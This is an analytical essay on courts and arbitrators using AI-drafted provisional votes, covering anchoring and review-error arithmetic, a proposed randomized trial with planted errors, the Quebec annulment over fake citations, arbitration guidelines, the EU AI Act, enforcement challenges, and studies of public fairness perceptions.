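A warning may help more when people can check the AI's answer themselves. Anyone can check a tissue sample by looking at the colours, but nobody can tell by looking at a defendant whether he will reoffend. A provisional vote contains claims of both kinds. A warning such as "The draft may omit evidence, so open the sales ledger" tells the judge what to check, which "AI can make mistakes" does not. Training might also teach judges where to look. Mehmood and colleagues found that a short course changed what Pakistani judges asked their assistant to do, but their trial did not measure anchoring. Judges in the older experiments were influenced by settlement demands that they were legally required to ignore, which suggests that a brief printed warning may do little to prevent anchoring.

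### Taking out the single answer

The software could give the judge a list of issues instead of a proposed outcome. In the factory owner's case, the list would cover whether the supplier delivered late, whether the owner agreed to a new date, and which orders he lost as a result, with a link to the documents for each issue. The judge would then have no figure of 700,000 to adjust from and no proposed winner to confirm.

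A list can still steer her. If it includes a question about the size of the owner's loss but none about whether he could have hired a replacement machine, she may never consider that he should have. The order of reading may also matter. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment on consumers in which an AI summary of a product influenced people's opinions and willingness to buy more when they read it before other users' reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position. If judges behave similarly, they should read the parties' submissions before any AI summary, even one that names no winner. The AAA's new filing procedure reverses that order.

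The list also lacks much of what supporters want. The judge still has to reach the decision and write it herself, and two judges with the same list may decide differently.

In Volokh's version, the AI still helps with drafting, but it writes a persuasive opinion for each side. The judge reads the best case for 700,000 and the best case for nothing, and adopts or adapts one of them. Some evidence from human advocates supports this approach. In the pooled experiments on anchoring, a second figure from the other side weakened the effect of the first in some comparisons but not in others. A court could also randomize which draft the judge reads first, so that neither side always benefits from the order.

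Two drafts take longer to read than one, and they can make a clear case look close. If a claim is hopeless because the owner sued three years too late, the software will still produce the best argument it can for him, in the same confident prose as the argument against. A judge who is used to ruling somewhere between two reasonable positions might award him part of what he claimed. The software could label one side's draft as much weaker, but it would then be giving the judge a provisional vote again.

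Another option is to ask several models to vote. The three Kleros members who ran the test on customer complaints favour this, and it would have exposed the disagreement between ChatGPT and Claude. But a judge may find it harder to reject three models than one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats the pressure to conform as a drawback of advice from several AIs, to be weighed against any gain in accuracy.

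Her reluctance would be justified if the models made their mistakes independently, but they learn from much of the same text. Suppose that three models are each wrong in 20 of 100 cases. In ten cases, the same misleading precedent leads all three to the wrong answer. In the other 90, each model makes ten more mistakes, independently of the others. On average, the results are as follows.

| The three models | Cases | Majority wrong | Share wrong |
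|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 73.3 | 10.1 | 14% |
| Split two to one | 26.7 | 3.0 | 11% |
| Total | 100 | 13.1 | 13% |

The majority makes 13 mistakes, compared with 20 for any single model. But most of those 13 are in unanimous cases, so a judge who relaxed when the models agreed and concentrated on the splits would be likely to miss them. If the models shared fewer mistakes, splits would be the better warning. A court would have to check some unanimous votes too, to find out how often its models make the same mistake.

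### Letting the parties find the mistakes

Judge Karin Schwartz, writing in the Daily Journal, proposes an agentic referee that would leave most of the checking to the parties. It is meant for disputes over discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side demands documents and answers from the other. A single motion can contain hundreds of separate disputes, and in the civil department where she recently presided, the next free hearing date was more than four months away.

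Both parties would have to consent. The AI would receive the papers the judge normally receives and propose a reasoned ruling on each request. Both parties would see the full proposal, and either could object to any part. The judge would then decide only the disputed items herself, perhaps a handful instead of hundreds. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar proposal for algorithmic decisions in general, with human experts reviewing them through an appeals process.

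The lawyers know the documents better than the judge does, and each side has a strong reason to look for errors that hurt it. The AAA's service lacks this check because its parties never see the draft award. But how well the check works depends on the lawyers. Suppose the AI makes 20 mistakes, ten against each side. A company with a large legal team spots nine of the ten that hurt it, while its opponent's only lawyer spots three. If the judge corrects every mistake the parties raise, the total falls from 20 to eight, but seven of those eight favour the company.

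Partly for this reason, Schwartz limits the scheme to parties who have lawyers and are of roughly equal strength, and she would leave severe sanctions, such as ending a case as a punishment, to a human judge. She describes an idea for a pilot but reports no trial of it.

The scheme doesn't remove anchoring from the items that reach the judge, because she would see the AI's ruling before making her own. A court could combine the scheme with the human-first order by telling her which requests are in dispute, but not who objected or what the AI proposed, and having her rule on them from the original papers. She would have only a handful of rulings to make, so the extra work would be small.

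### What happens to the time saved?

The law firm HSF Kramer asks how arbitrators can check an AI's output and still save the time the AI is supposed to save them. This is hardest when the judge decides before seeing the AI's vote. Suppose a case takes a judge ten hours, six to read the file and decide and four to write the judgment. If she starts from a provisional vote, she might spend two hours checking it and one editing, which saves seven hours. If she decides first, she still needs the six hours, plus one to compare her view with the AI's and one to edit a draft, which saves two.

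A court might accept that. Judges such as Jessner and Patterson say they already decide first and use AI for the writing, so opening the AI's vote afterwards would give them a second opinion on top of the time they already save. But a Brazilian judge with 56 minutes for each ruling can't begin every case with a full independent analysis, whatever the software does later.

As a compromise, the judge could read only the two sides' main submissions, write three lines saying who should win, how much to award and why, and then open the AI's provisional vote. Her note would be less reliable than a full analysis, but it would give her a view of her own to compare with the vote. Nobody in these experiments had a file too long to read, so the results can't show how much a hasty first view would protect against anchoring.

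Another reply is to sample. The court picks one case in ten at random, and the judge decides it in full before she sees the vote. With the figures above, the average case takes

0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5 hours

which keeps most of the saving. The software should make the selection, and make it before anyone opens the vote, because judges who chose for themselves might pick the easy files.

Sampling does little to protect the litigants in the other nine cases, and its main use is to show the court how the AI's vote affects them. Suppose that judges agree with the AI in 80% of the sampled cases, where they decided first, and in 95% of the rest. Because the sample is random, the 15-point difference estimates how often the vote changes the result. The same subtraction revealed the influence of the risk score in Dane County. The estimate requires a fair number of cases, since with 100 in the sample,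 the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. It also does not show whether the changes were improvements. To find out, another judge would have to review the sampled cases in which the judge and the AI differed, without knowing which decision was the AI's.

A court could also reserve the human-first order for close or serious cases. Serious cases are easy to identify from the sum or sentence at stake, but close cases are harder to identify. If the court relies on the AI to find the close ones, the AI will not flag cases that it gets wrong with confidence, and the judge will have the least time to find the mistakes in those cases.

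### Why agreement rates can't show that review works

A court that wants to know whether its judges are really reviewing AI drafts will be tempted to count how often they change them. Suppose that an AI writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 reach the wrong result. The reviewers correct 40 of those. They also wrongly change 5% of the 900 sound drafts, which is 45. The number of wrong decisions is now

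100 − 40 + 45 = 105

The humans changed 85 outcomes and left the court slightly worse off than if it had issued every draft unread.

A court whose reviewers corrected 80 mistakes and changed only five correct results to wrong ones would report the same 85 changes, but end with 25 wrong decisions. As with overrides of a risk score, we can't distinguish the two courts by the number of changes alone.

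Review reduces errors only if it corrects more drafts than it spoils. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers who correct 40% of the mistakes must spoil fewer than 40 of the 900 sound drafts, or 4.4%. This gets harder as the AI improves. If only 50 drafts were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 20 and spoil 5% of the other 950, or about 48, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 78.

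A very low rate of changes is just as hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that prison officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. They contrast this with the tool's record, since only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The officials may be obeying the tool blindly, but the 3.2% covers every rating, including those of prisoners whom any official would call low-risk, so it doesn't show what officials do in doubtful cases.

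### A test that could settle it

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were professionals doing their own job, so it would be rash to assume that training will protect judges.

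A version for judges could use closed files with the names removed, so that no litigant is at risk. The researchers would assign each file at random to one of three conditions. In the AI-first condition, the judge opens the provisional vote with the file. In the human-first condition, she records an outcome, a sum and her main reason before opening the vote. In the third, she works without AI. Every judge would work under all three conditions on different files, because some judges are better or faster than others.

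Some of the drafts would contain a planted error with a clear right answer, such as a missed deadline, a repealed statute, or damages for orders that the sales ledger shows as cancelled. At least one type of error should be an omission, because a judge can't find a missing email by checking the draft's citations. The other drafts would be correct, so that the researchers could count how often judges change a right result to a wrong one as well as how often they catch mistakes. The researchers would also record how long each judge took and which documents she opened.

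The trial would not have to be enormous. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of caught errors from 40% to 55%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.15² ≈ 170

decisions on files with a planted error. If each judge handled two such files per condition, that would take 85 judges, or somewhat more because decisions by the same judge tend to be alike. Guthrie and colleagues recruited 167 federal magistrate judges for a single study. The difficulty is that errors must be rare enough to seem natural. If half the drafts are faulty, the judges will soon become suspicious. If only one in ten is, each condition needs 1,700 drafts.

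Planted errors can't test close cases, which have no agreed answer. For those, the researchers could vary the direction of the vote. All the judges would read the same file, but half would receive a draft in favour of the claimant and half a draft in favour of the respondent, both competently argued. If 70% of judges find for the claimant after reading the first draft and 40% after reading the second, the direction of the vote has shifted the result by 30 percentage points. If the gap is only 10 points in the human-first condition, the order of work has removed two-thirds of the influence. Giving other judges the outcome without reasons would show how much of the influence came from the argument.

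A court could not plant errors or reverse provisional votes in live cases, but it could randomise the order of work and compare how long cases take and how often decisions are appealed or reversed. It should keep some judges on one order instead of switching them from case to case. As Raji and Liu argue about risk scores, a judge who uses the tool in only some of her cases may treat it differently from one who uses it every day.

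## Is the decision still legally the judge's or the tribunal's own?

Judges and arbitrators must decide their cases personally and may not delegate the decision. Most rules on AI apply this principle by letting software assist with a decision but not make it. A provisional vote is hard to classify under these rules, because the human makes the final decision but the software has already worked out a complete answer.

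### An award annulled in Quebec

The most direct ruling so far is the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), in which Justice Martin Sheehan annulled an arbitral award. A care provider had claimed about $1.2 million from a health authority for a period when its beds were available but empty. Their agreement required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost 33 months after the authority's final refusal, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

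In his own legal reasoning, the arbitrator relied on one article that nobody could find and four decisions that did not exist. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI and given up his role of checking the result.

Sheehan could not annul the award for an error of law, because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration. Instead, he found that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure. The parties had to choose their arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to expect that the person they chose would decide the case. He also relied on the value of writing reasons. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed in an earlier case that a judge often discovers that a first impression was wrong only when trying to justify it.

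Justice Aidan Xu of Singapore's High Court, quoted in Bell's *Fabrication and Delegation* (2025), sees a "meaningful distinction" between making a decision and writing a judgment. Singapore's courts are therefore experimenting with AI drafts. If Xu is right, a judge who decides first and has software write the reasons has delegated nothing important, but on the Quebec judges' view she has given up the check that writing provides.

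The invented citations prove that the arbitrator didn't check his sources, but they don't as clearly prove that he delegated the decision. He might have read the agreement, decided for himself that the notice was far too late, and then asked a chatbot for supporting authorities. Sheehan needed only to find delegation more likely than not, and he considered that conclusion inevitable because every authority the arbitrator relied on was fictitious. But an arbitrator who signed an AI's draft without opening the case file would pass this test if the draft cited only genuine cases.

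The award may have reached the right result. Sheehan cites a genuine decision in which the Court of Appeal upheld a contractual duty to give notice of a claim within 120 days. He still found that the breach had probably affected the outcome, because looking up the cases might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. The parties now have to choose a new arbitrator. A party in Quebec can therefore get an award overturned on this ground without showing that its result was wrong.

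Sheehan did not object to all use of AI. Arbitrators may still use research assistants and clerks, he wrote, and an award might survive if the AI played a small part or the issue was minor. The law firm BLG, in *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), reads the ruling as guidance for judges' decisions too. Some of the reasoning carries over, such as the value of writing reasons, but litigants don't choose their judge from a list. Sheehan also left open whether an appeal court could uphold a correct decision despite this kind of breach.

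### What the rules for arbitrators allow

The strictest wording is in the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration* (2025) from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb), a professional body. It states that tribunals should avoid delegating legal analysis, research, or the application of law to facts if doing so "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". A provisional vote applies the law to the facts, and it is useful only if it can influence the decision.

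Taken literally, this advice would also rule out most AI legal research, which is useful only if it can influence a decision. Yet the same guideline encourages arbitrators to consider using AI to improve their decision-making. The two passages are consistent if "delegating" means letting the software do the arbitrator's analysis for her. Under that reading, she could analyse the case herself and then open the provisional vote as a check. An arbitrator who started from the vote would find it harder to show that she had delegated none of the analysis.

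The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center takes a similar position in its final 2024 guidelines. According to Aceris Law, Guideline 6 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their personal mandate to AI or let it replace their independent analysis of the facts, law and evidence. The National Academy of Arbitrators, whose members decide disputes between employers and unions in North America, issued Advisory Opinion 28 in March 2026. The opinion requires both parties' consent for AI to assist with any decision-making function, so a provisional vote is possible if they agree.

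These bodies differ more over what the parties should know than over who should decide.

| Text | Limit on the arbitrator's use of AI | The parties' role |
|---|---|---|
| Ciarb guideline | Avoid delegating analysis that could influence a decision | Tribunal should consult them, and not use the tool if they disagree |
| Silicon Valley guidelines | AI must not replace independent analysis | No general disclosure; tribunal must disclose before relying on AI information from outside the record |
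| Advisory Opinion 28 | AI may aid the arbitrator but not take over the decision | Disclosure of AI research, summaries and drafting; mutual consent if AI assists with deciding |
| AAA rules for AI-led arbitration | Software drafts the award; arbitrator reviews and signs it | Both must opt in |

An arbitrator who asks a chatbot who should win, without disclosing it, could therefore breach the labour arbitrators' opinion but still comply with the Silicon Valley guidelines on disclosure, if the answer added nothing from outside the record. Whether she also breaches the parties' agreement depends on which text, if any, they adopted.

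Parties who want a provisional vote should say so expressly. Ciarb offers a template agreement that allows the tribunal to use any AI tools it considers appropriate, provided that it discloses them in advance and still analyses the facts, law and evidence itself. But another clause gives Ciarb's guideline, which advises against delegating analysis, priority over the agreement if the two conflict. If parties sign the template unchanged, that advice could still apply even though they have agreed to the use of AI.

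### What the rules for judges allow

A judge's power doesn't come from the parties, so their consent may not be enough. The Superior Court of Quebec quotes the Canadian Judicial Council as stating that no judge may delegate decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. Sheehan took this to prohibit delegating the drafting of a judgment as well. His reading goes beyond the words he quotes, which concern only the decision.

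New South Wales is stricter than most places. Its Supreme Court tells judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons, or to analyse evidence in preparation for writing them. In a speech, Bell, the state's chief justice, describes two advisory arrangements, one in which AI checks a human's conclusion and one in which a human checks the AI's. He calls the second, in which AI writes the first draft, "particularly insidious". Earlier in the speech, he says that AI can make a document look articulate and authoritative, and that judges and arbitrators tend to respond well to such work. That would be a reason to object specifically to the AI going first, since the judge sees its polished answer before forming her own.

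The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 is more permissive. It warns against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases and tells users to verify AI output, but lets individual courts set their own policies. English guidance of 2025 makes judges personally responsible for material issued in their name and doesn't recommend AI chatbots for legal analysis. In Germany, the Frankfurt District Court has adopted an IBM tool for the 10,000 to 15,000 airline passenger claims it receives each year. Bell says the tool suggests facts and reasoning for a draft opinion, which the judge edits before issuing the decision. A judge in Sydney would break her court's rules by working this way.

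The European Union's AI Act regulates provisional votes rather than banning them. Annex III, point 8(a), classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution if, according to recital 61, the outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system that proposes who should win clearly falls within this description. Recital 61 also states that AI may support judges but final decision-making must remain a human activity. The duties for these systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027.

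Article 14 requires that the people responsible for human oversight of a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A court could meet this last requirement with a training session and a notice on the screen, but the experiments with warnings showed that people who know about a bias can still be subject to it. Article 14 also sets no limit on how often reviewers may miss a mistake.

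The order of work could affect whether the high-risk duties apply. Article 6 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, do preparatory work, or improve the result of a human activity that is already complete. Software that polishes a judgment the judge has written might qualify, while software that proposes the outcome almost certainly would not. A tool that writes full reasons for a result the judge has chosen is harder to classify. The judge has reached a decision but has not written the judgment, so the classification depends on the same disagreement that separates the judges in Quebec from Justice Xu.

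The Council of Europe's 2018 charter on AI in courts similarly provides that judges should be able to review the data behind a result and should not be bound by the result when the particular case calls for something else. Like most of these texts, it protects the judge's freedom to disagree with the software. Almost all critics of provisional votes accept that judges have this freedom, but they doubt that judges will use it often enough.

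### Is the AI like a tribunal secretary?

Arbitrators already get help from tribunal secretaries, usually younger lawyers who organise the file and sometimes draft documents. According to Aceris Law, tribunals may "under no circumstances" delegate decision-making to a secretary under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), but LCIA guidance allows secretaries to prepare first drafts of awards if the parties approve and the tribunal supervises. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) is stricter. Under its guidance, using a secretary doesn't release arbitrators from their duty to review the file and draft their decisions personally. An arbitrator who edited an AI's draft award would be doing something close to what the LCIA allows with a human secretary, but would have trouble meeting the ICC's standard.

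In the English case P v Q (2017), the chairman of a tribunal meant to email his secretary to ask for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but sent the message to someone on a party's legal team. That party asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators, partly for allowing too much delegation. The judge refused. He accepted that an arbitrator can receive an assistant's view on the merits and still decide independently, though he thought it best practice not to ask for one.

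Russia raised a similar complaint after a tribunal ordered it in 2014 to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. The tribunal's assistant had recorded more hours than any of the three arbitrators, and a linguist Russia hired concluded that he had probably written most of the key sections of the awards. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected the complaint in 2020, reasoning that even if the assistant had written those sections, the arbitrators had adopted the text and taken responsibility for it.

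Both cases help the supporters of provisional votes. An arbitrator may hear someone else's view on the merits, and may sign words that someone else wrote, without necessarily giving up the decision. But P v Q rests on a belief that trained professionals can set aside an opinion they have heard. In the experiments on anchoring, judges were influenced by figures they were legally required to ignore. The English judge was applying a legal standard and had no such evidence to weigh, so a court that had it might be less confident.

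An AI also differs from a tribunal secretary in ways that weaken the comparison. As Aceris Law points out, a secretary is an identified person with duties of independence and confidentiality, while an arbitrator may know little about an AI's sources or what happens to the documents she uploads. The parties can look up a secretary's career and object to him if he used to work for the other side, but they can't check a model unless they know which one the arbitrator is using, and even then an update may have changed it. One model could also propose the same mistaken reading of a standard contract to hundreds of tribunals, whereas a bad secretary affects only the tribunals he works for.

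### Must the parties see the vote?

A party generally has a right to answer the case against it. Whether this right extends to the AI's vote depends on what the vote contains. Suppose the factory owner and the supplier take their dispute to an arbitrator, and the AI flags a clause neither side has mentioned, which requires claims to be made within a year. Many legal systems let arbitrators do their own legal research, but they may not be allowed to decide a case on a point the parties have never discussed. As Aceris Law advises, the arbitrator should put the clause to them first. The owner might have an email in which the supplier agreed to ignore the deadline.

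The answer is less clear when the AI only weighs arguments that the parties have already made. A judge doesn't normally show the parties her clerk's memo, so by analogy she could keep the AI's vote to herself. But the vote may misstate one side's argument, and only that side is likely to notice. Ciarb warns that an AI tool might limit the arbitrator to a selection of the arguments and exhibits, although the parties have a right to have all of them considered.

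Even the most detailed disclosure procedure, in Ciarb's longer model order, does not require the tribunal to show the parties what the AI produced, so they would know that a provisional vote was coming but might never read it. The order classifies as "High Risk" any use with the potential for "a non-human influence on the award". Before such a use, the tribunal must name the tool, describe the use and give the parties 14 days to comment. Either party can ask for a hearing. The tribunal then has 14 days to confirm in writing that it will go ahead and explain how it will reduce the risks. If it misses that deadline, it may not use the tool. The procedure could also take a month or more, as long as a whole case should take under the AAA's AI service.

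Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets litigants who are significantly affected by a decision ask, after it is made, for an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in it. The explanation would help a litigant considering an appeal, but it would come too late to correct the vote.

The usual objection to showing the parties more is that deliberations are secret. Arbitrators must keep their discussions confidential so that they can speak freely and change their minds. The duty has another purpose in Quebec, where the Superior Court quotes an earlier ruling that arbitrators must not discuss the case with third parties once they have begun to deliberate, so that the award reflects their opinion alone. Sheehan suggests that uploading the file to a chatbot at that stage might breach the duty, because the information could leave the tribunal's control.

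A tribunal could avoid much of this conflict by separating two kinds of exchange with the software. If the AI produces its vote from the file alone, before the arbitrators start deliberating, they could send it to both parties without revealing what they think, much as the Riverside appeal court sends out its tentative opinions. If an arbitrator later types that she doubts the owner's expert and asks whether the damages should be lower, her question reveals her thinking, so she has good reason to keep it confidential and not to enter it into a system that stores her questions.

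Disclosing the vote to the parties before the award would take time, since each side would want to reply to the vote and then perhaps to the other's reply. A tribunal could limit each side to a few pages on errors and omissions. Even then, the side that the vote went against would have a stronger incentive to write, so the tribunal would mostly hear why the vote was wrong.

### Could a court refuse to enforce the award?

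Most countries have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which their courts enforce arbitral awards from abroad. Article V lists the few grounds on which a court may refuse, and for most of them the burden of proof is on the losing party. A court may refuse, for example, if that party proves that it could not present its case, or that the tribunal's composition or the procedure did not match what the parties had agreed. A court may also refuse if enforcement would violate its own country's public policy, but Bell explains that courts apply this ground narrowly, to awards that offend fundamental ideas of morality and justice.

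If both parties expressly agreed to a provisional vote, the ground about procedure should not apply. Rules in some countries, including the Netherlands and Scotland, that an arbitrator must be a natural person should not apply either, since a human signs the award. A party contesting the award would have to rely on public policy or on unfairness in how the tribunal used the vote.

Bell collects scholars' public policy arguments against AI arbitrators: models may carry biases from their training data, they have few public awards to learn from, and the public may lose confidence in decisions that lack human understanding. These objections are weaker when a human arbitrator makes the final decision. Bell's concern about reasons, which Posner shares, is harder to dismiss. If the arbitrator adopts an AI's answer and its after-the-fact explanation without working through the case, the award gives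 reasons that may not have influenced anyone's decision.

Bell also considers machine bias worse than human bias, because the parties can watch how a human arbitrator asks questions and whether she listens. Learned Hand's founder argues the opposite, that a machine can at least be tested. Both arguments support disclosure, since a party can neither observe nor test a system it doesn't know about.

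An arbitrator who uses a provisional vote without telling the parties takes a greater risk. The grounds for annulling an award in Quebec closely resemble those in Article V, and Sheehan's reasoning about the agreed procedure could persuade a court elsewhere to refuse enforcement. His ruling doesn't bind foreign courts, though, and the fake citations made the case unusually easy to decide.

The losing party may do better to complain about what is in the award than about who wrote it. If the arbitrator decides against the factory owner because of the one-year clause, and nobody mentioned that clause in the submissions or at the hearing, the owner can complain that he had no chance to answer the point and use the record to prove it. He doesn't need to know whether the idea came from an AI, a secretary or the arbitrator's own reading. Australian law treats a breach of natural justice in making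 the award as a violation of public policy, so he could raise that ground there too.

Bell mentions the possibility of enforcing only the parts of an award that a human wrote, if technology could identify them. That might work if the AI had drafted only a separate ruling on legal costs. It would not help if the AI had drafted the finding that the supplier was liable and the arbitrator had calculated the damages, because the damages can't be enforced without the finding of liability.

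### How would anyone prove it?

LaPaglia v. Valve, the best-known American challenge, shows that a party who suspects an arbitrator of relying on AI may have little evidence. An AAA arbitrator ruled in January 2025 against John LaPaglia and 22 other consumers who had brought claims against the video game company Valve. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

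According to Bell, LaPaglia's lawyers pointed out that the arbitrator had talked about using ChatGPT to write an article for an aviation club, had said he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and had issued the award 15 days after the last brief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the petition's other evidence. The award contained statements about the games industry that no one had made in the arbitration, including that the children's game Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph containing these statements, and the answer was AI.

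Valve replied that this was thin evidence about one paragraph of a long award. It added that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented, and that the petition attributed a quotation to a case that did not contain it.

The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right. The sum in dispute did not exceed $75,000, the threshold for a federal case between citizens of different states. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) adds that a Supreme Court precedent, Badgerow, prevented the court from looking through the petition to the underlying dispute to find another basis for jurisdiction. Consumers with small claims may therefore have trouble getting a federal court to examine an arbitrator's use of AI, although small claims are where AI arbitration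 is expected to bring the largest savings.

Better detection software would not solve the problem. Suppose that AI wrote the text of 20 awards out of 100. A detector correctly flags 16 of them, and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 that humans wrote. In 12 of the 16, the arbitrator decided the case alone and used AI only for the writing. Of the 24 awards the detector flags, only

16 − 12 = 4

involve an arbitrator who let the software decide. The detector would also miss an arbitrator who adopted the AI's vote and wrote it up in her own words.

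Courts have found it easier to determine whether a decision was an official's own when the official could describe how he made it. The Superior Court of Quebec discusses Canadian immigration cases in which applicants objected to officers' use of a program called Chinook. The Federal Court rejected the complaints because the evidence showed that an officer had made each decision. But Chinook only displays information from the case file more conveniently, and according to the government it contains no AI for decision-making. An officer's statement that he decided the case himself is more convincing when the software did not suggest an outcome.

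The guidelines for arbitrators don't specify what evidence would show whether a decision is still the arbitrator's own. Ciarb tells arbitrators to keep their judgement independent, verify what the AI produces and take responsibility for the award. Adams and Reese's *AI in Arbitration* observes that the AAA's standards for AI, which list principles such as accountability and transparency, don't clearly explain how a party would prove misuse or what the remedy would be. Aceris Law suggests asking whether the analysis and decision remain "genuinely those of the arbitrator", which is the right question but leaves open how to answer it.

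Taking responsibility for a decision is an especially poor test of whether the decision is one's own. An arbitrator who signs an award she hasn't read is just as responsible for it as one who spent a month on it. Signing lets the parties know whom to blame and may make her more careful, but it is no evidence of how she reached the result.

A few rules would be easier to check. An institution could require the human-first order, with a written note of the arbitrator's first view, or require her to explain in the award why she accepted the AI's view on the most contested issue. It could check whether she had done these things without knowing what she was thinking. An arbitrator could still treat the requirements as a formality, but she would have to do some of the work to write a plausible note.

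Secrecy would limit access even to those records. In P v Q, the English court also refused to order the arbitrators to hand over their communications with the secretary. An institution could keep the arbitrator's first note under seal and release it only to a court hearing a serious challenge. The court could then compare what she thought before she saw the AI's vote with what she signed. In the Quebec case, Justice Sheehan had only five false references from which to work out what the arbitrator had done.

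## Do parties and the public accept a decision made after an AI's recommendation?

People generally rate a decision by a machine alone as less fair than one by a judge. But in the largest experiments, they rated a judge who had consulted an algorithm about as highly as one who hadn't. Courts care about these ratings because litigants who consider a procedure fair are more likely to cooperate and to trust the court afterwards. Participants cared much less, though, about how carefully the human had reviewed the case than about whether a human had decided it.

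### A human, a machine or both

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones, although the difference disappeared in some circumstances. They and two colleagues then tested an arrangement much closer to a provisional vote in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026). In two online experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration.

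The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read about one of three kinds of court. In the first, an algorithm decided alone. In the second, a human decided without an algorithm. In the third, a hybrid court, a human consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. The researchers also varied the human's effort in the human and hybrid courts, with some participants reading about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

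Participants rated the algorithm's court less fair than the human court, but they rated the hybrid court as fair as the human court, even when the human's review was brief.

The hybrid court closed the whole gap among White and conservative participants, but only part of it among Black liberals.

| Participants | Algorithm alone | Hybrid | Human alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
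| Group A | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 = 100% |
| Group B | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 40% |

Group B also starts with a smaller gap, because it thinks less of the human court. Something similar may be true of the real participants. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), a summary of the first experiment, reports a smaller gap among Black participants than among White ones. University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), a summary of both experiments, emphasises that Black participants rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did. The published article narrows the exception to Black liberals. These accounts are compatible, but the shifting emphasis suggests that the finding about race is less settled than the main result. A criminal court should still take the finding seriously, because an average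 across the public can hide distrust among people who have more reason than most to worry about biased decisions.

The main result is unlikely to be due to a small sample. If the 7,651 participants were split evenly, each of the five conditions would have had about 1,530 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. A separate experiment with 264 people also found that a decision by a human and an AI together seemed about as fair as a human's, while an AI's seemed less fair. But with about 88 people per group, it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

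Other studies are less favourable to combining human and AI judgment. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes earlier research in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but not as fair as purely human ones. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) lists a study of public trust by race and ethnicity in which people trusted judges who relied on their expertise alone more than judges who used AI, and saw AI as amplifying existing biases.

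Part of the disagreement may come from what people were asked. A person may consider a procedure fair and still trust the judge less for needing help. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* separates some of these attitudes by asking both how legitimate a judge's decision-making process was and whether judges are fair and impartial.

The public sometimes cares how much effort the human puts in. In an earlier experiment on predictive policing, school admissions and refugees, people gave the highest fairness ratings to decisions in which a human worked closely with a machine. They rated decisions with little human involvement as fair as those made by a human alone.

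Participants in such experiments usually judge somebody else's case. A party with 900,000 at stake may look more closely at who did the work, especially after losing. Parties to an arbitration must also agree to the procedure, and the slow start of the AAA's service suggests that this is a bigger step than giving it a good rating.

### Which part of the work may the AI do?

A survey of 269 people in Lithuania in May and June 2021 divided a judge's work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it, for example by writing up the verdict. For each stage, respondents chose the level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, that they thought would best ensure a fair verdict.

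Forty percent of respondents chose the middle level for gathering information. Only 17–21% did so for each of the other stages (analysing, selecting and implementing), where a low level was the most common choice. Respondents did not clearly distinguish between these three stages.

Judging by these answers, the public would be more comfortable with software that compiles a chronology of the factory owner's emails than with software that proposes who should win. Similarly, in American research by the National Center for State Courts and Thomson Reuters, over 70% of court users supported AI in auxiliary functions. But Judge Dominguez Braswell warns that gathering information can also steer a ruling, so people may be most comfortable with a use of AI whose influence is hardest to see.

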